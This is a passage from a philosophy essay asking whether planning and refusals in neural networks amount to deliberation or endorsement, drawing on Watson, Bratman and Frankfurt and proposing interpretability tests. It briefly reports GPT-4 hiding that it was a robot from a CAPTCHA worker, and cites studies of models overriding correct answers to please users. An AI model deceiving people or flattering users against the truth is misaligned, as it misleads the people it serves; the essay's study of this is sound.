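On Watson's theory, the network would need to judge the sacrifice best. The value head's higher rating of the sacrifice doesn't show this, because it appears only in separate passes on later positions. In the pass that produces the move, the closest thing to an all-things-considered judgement is the final set of scores, which favour the safe move.

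The network's late layers give safety extra weight in many different positions. This learned tendency has effects similar to those of a policy in Bratman's sense, such as a manager's policy of ignoring personal dislikes. But the manager chose that policy and can reconsider it, which the network cannot do with its tendency. Korsgaard would also find no principle here for the network to test.

Neither move, then, is more the network's own than the other, even though the safe move is a mistake by the standard of training. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, people tend to count a desire that someone rejects as part of that person's true self if they think the desire is good. Observers may likewise see the sacrifice as Leela's own because they prefer winning moves.

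The question would be harder to answer for a language model. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer is readable in the middle layers before later layers override it, in one case because the model tended to please the user. The model might have learned standards about honesty relevant to that conflict, but researchers would still need to show that those standards are directed at the tendency to please, not just a third influence on the answer.

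### Four views of unwritten planning

The Sokoban agent is the strongest case for calling internal planning a partial form of deliberation, because it drops routes that fail and delays irreversible moves while its plan is poor. A person who did this in their head would count as thinking about what to do. Ryle's regress also supports this view, since written deliberation has to rely on unwritten steps somewhere. Lindsey also argues that introspection doesn't require words, because people who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect. These points make it reasonable to speak of partial deliberation about means, but they give no reason to think that more planning of this kind would turn into reflection on ends.

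Others would say that this sort of planning is only instrumental, meaning that it serves a goal someone else set. Millière and Buckner discuss a more sophisticated example than planning a rhyme. In a test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was one. Millière and Buckner think the model may have had something like an intention to deceive, but one "wholly determined" by the goal people had given it.

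This is the best description of the planning experiments so far. However, where an end came from can't be the whole objection, because people get many of their ends from biology and upbringing. Unlike people, these networks have not been shown to accept or reject the ends they were given.

Written reasoning has an advantage here because a model can write down a motive and then assess whether it is a good reason, which would also satisfy Bermúdez's demand for sentences. But text can have the right form without having the right influence on what the model does, as Haiku's working on the cosine problem showed. Researchers therefore need to test a written stance the same way as an unwritten one, by changing it and seeing whether the action changes. Written reasoning is still the better place to look for reflection, mainly because researchers can read what the stance is supposed to be about.

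The most sceptical view is that neither kind qualifies. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself and treat its actions as its own, and that language models lack this. In support, one could note that the same model may answer differently when run again. But much of the answer can be settled before any sampling. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to pick a topic 50 times, its choices were far more concentrated than the base model's. Still, a predictable choice isn't a commitment in Bratman's sense, which also requires some resistance to reconsidering. The sceptical view remains open, although it sets a higher standard than Frankfurt, who allows that a capricious preference can be a second-order volition.

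### A refusal without written reasoning

A hypothetical example shows what evidence would separate these possibilities. A user asks a language model, with its written reasoning switched off, to write a fake bank email asking a customer for their password. The model replies, "I can't help with that."

A model's reply alone reveals little about whether it deliberated. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay published by the Cosmos Institute, argues that when models decide well which requests to answer and which to deflect, they give evidence of skill at a kind of normative reasoning. That may be so, but a well-trained reflex could produce the same refusals.

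If the refusal is a reflex, researchers should find features for a suspicious request that promote refusal directly. Changing what the model represents about the consequences would make no difference. If they replaced its representation of a customer losing money with one of a training exercise everyone had agreed to, the model would still refuse as long as those features stayed active.

A model that weighs outcomes should respond to that change. Researchers should find representations of what would happen if the model helped and if it refused, each with its own value. Making one outcome look worse should shift the model's choice, while making both look worse by the same amount should mostly leave the choice unchanged. This would be real deliberation about what to do, though it would not yet involve a stance on a motive. It might satisfy much of Watson's theory if the values were the model's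 own judgements of what is worth doing.

To show that a refusal is endorsed, researchers would have to find a state that is about one of the model's own inclinations. Suppose the model is inclined both to please the user and to protect the customer. The state would be a preference for being moved by one of these inclinations over the other. Changing it should change which inclination the model acts on, even when researchers hold fixed the strength of both inclinations and the predicted outcomes.

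Something that merely made the model more likely to refuse could also pass that test, so researchers would need to vary the motive too. They could compare refusals meant to protect the customer with refusals meant only to get a good rating. The request and the reply would be identical, but a stance on motives should differ. For Korsgaard, the stance would also have to depend on whether the model treats the motive as a good reason. For Bratman, it should carry over to other requests where the same inclinations conflict.

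A negative result would be harder to interpret. A model's refusal, like the willing addict's drug-taking, could have two causes, a trained reflex and an endorsement, each sufficient on its own. To test for this, researchers would have to suppress the reflex first and see whether the model still refused.
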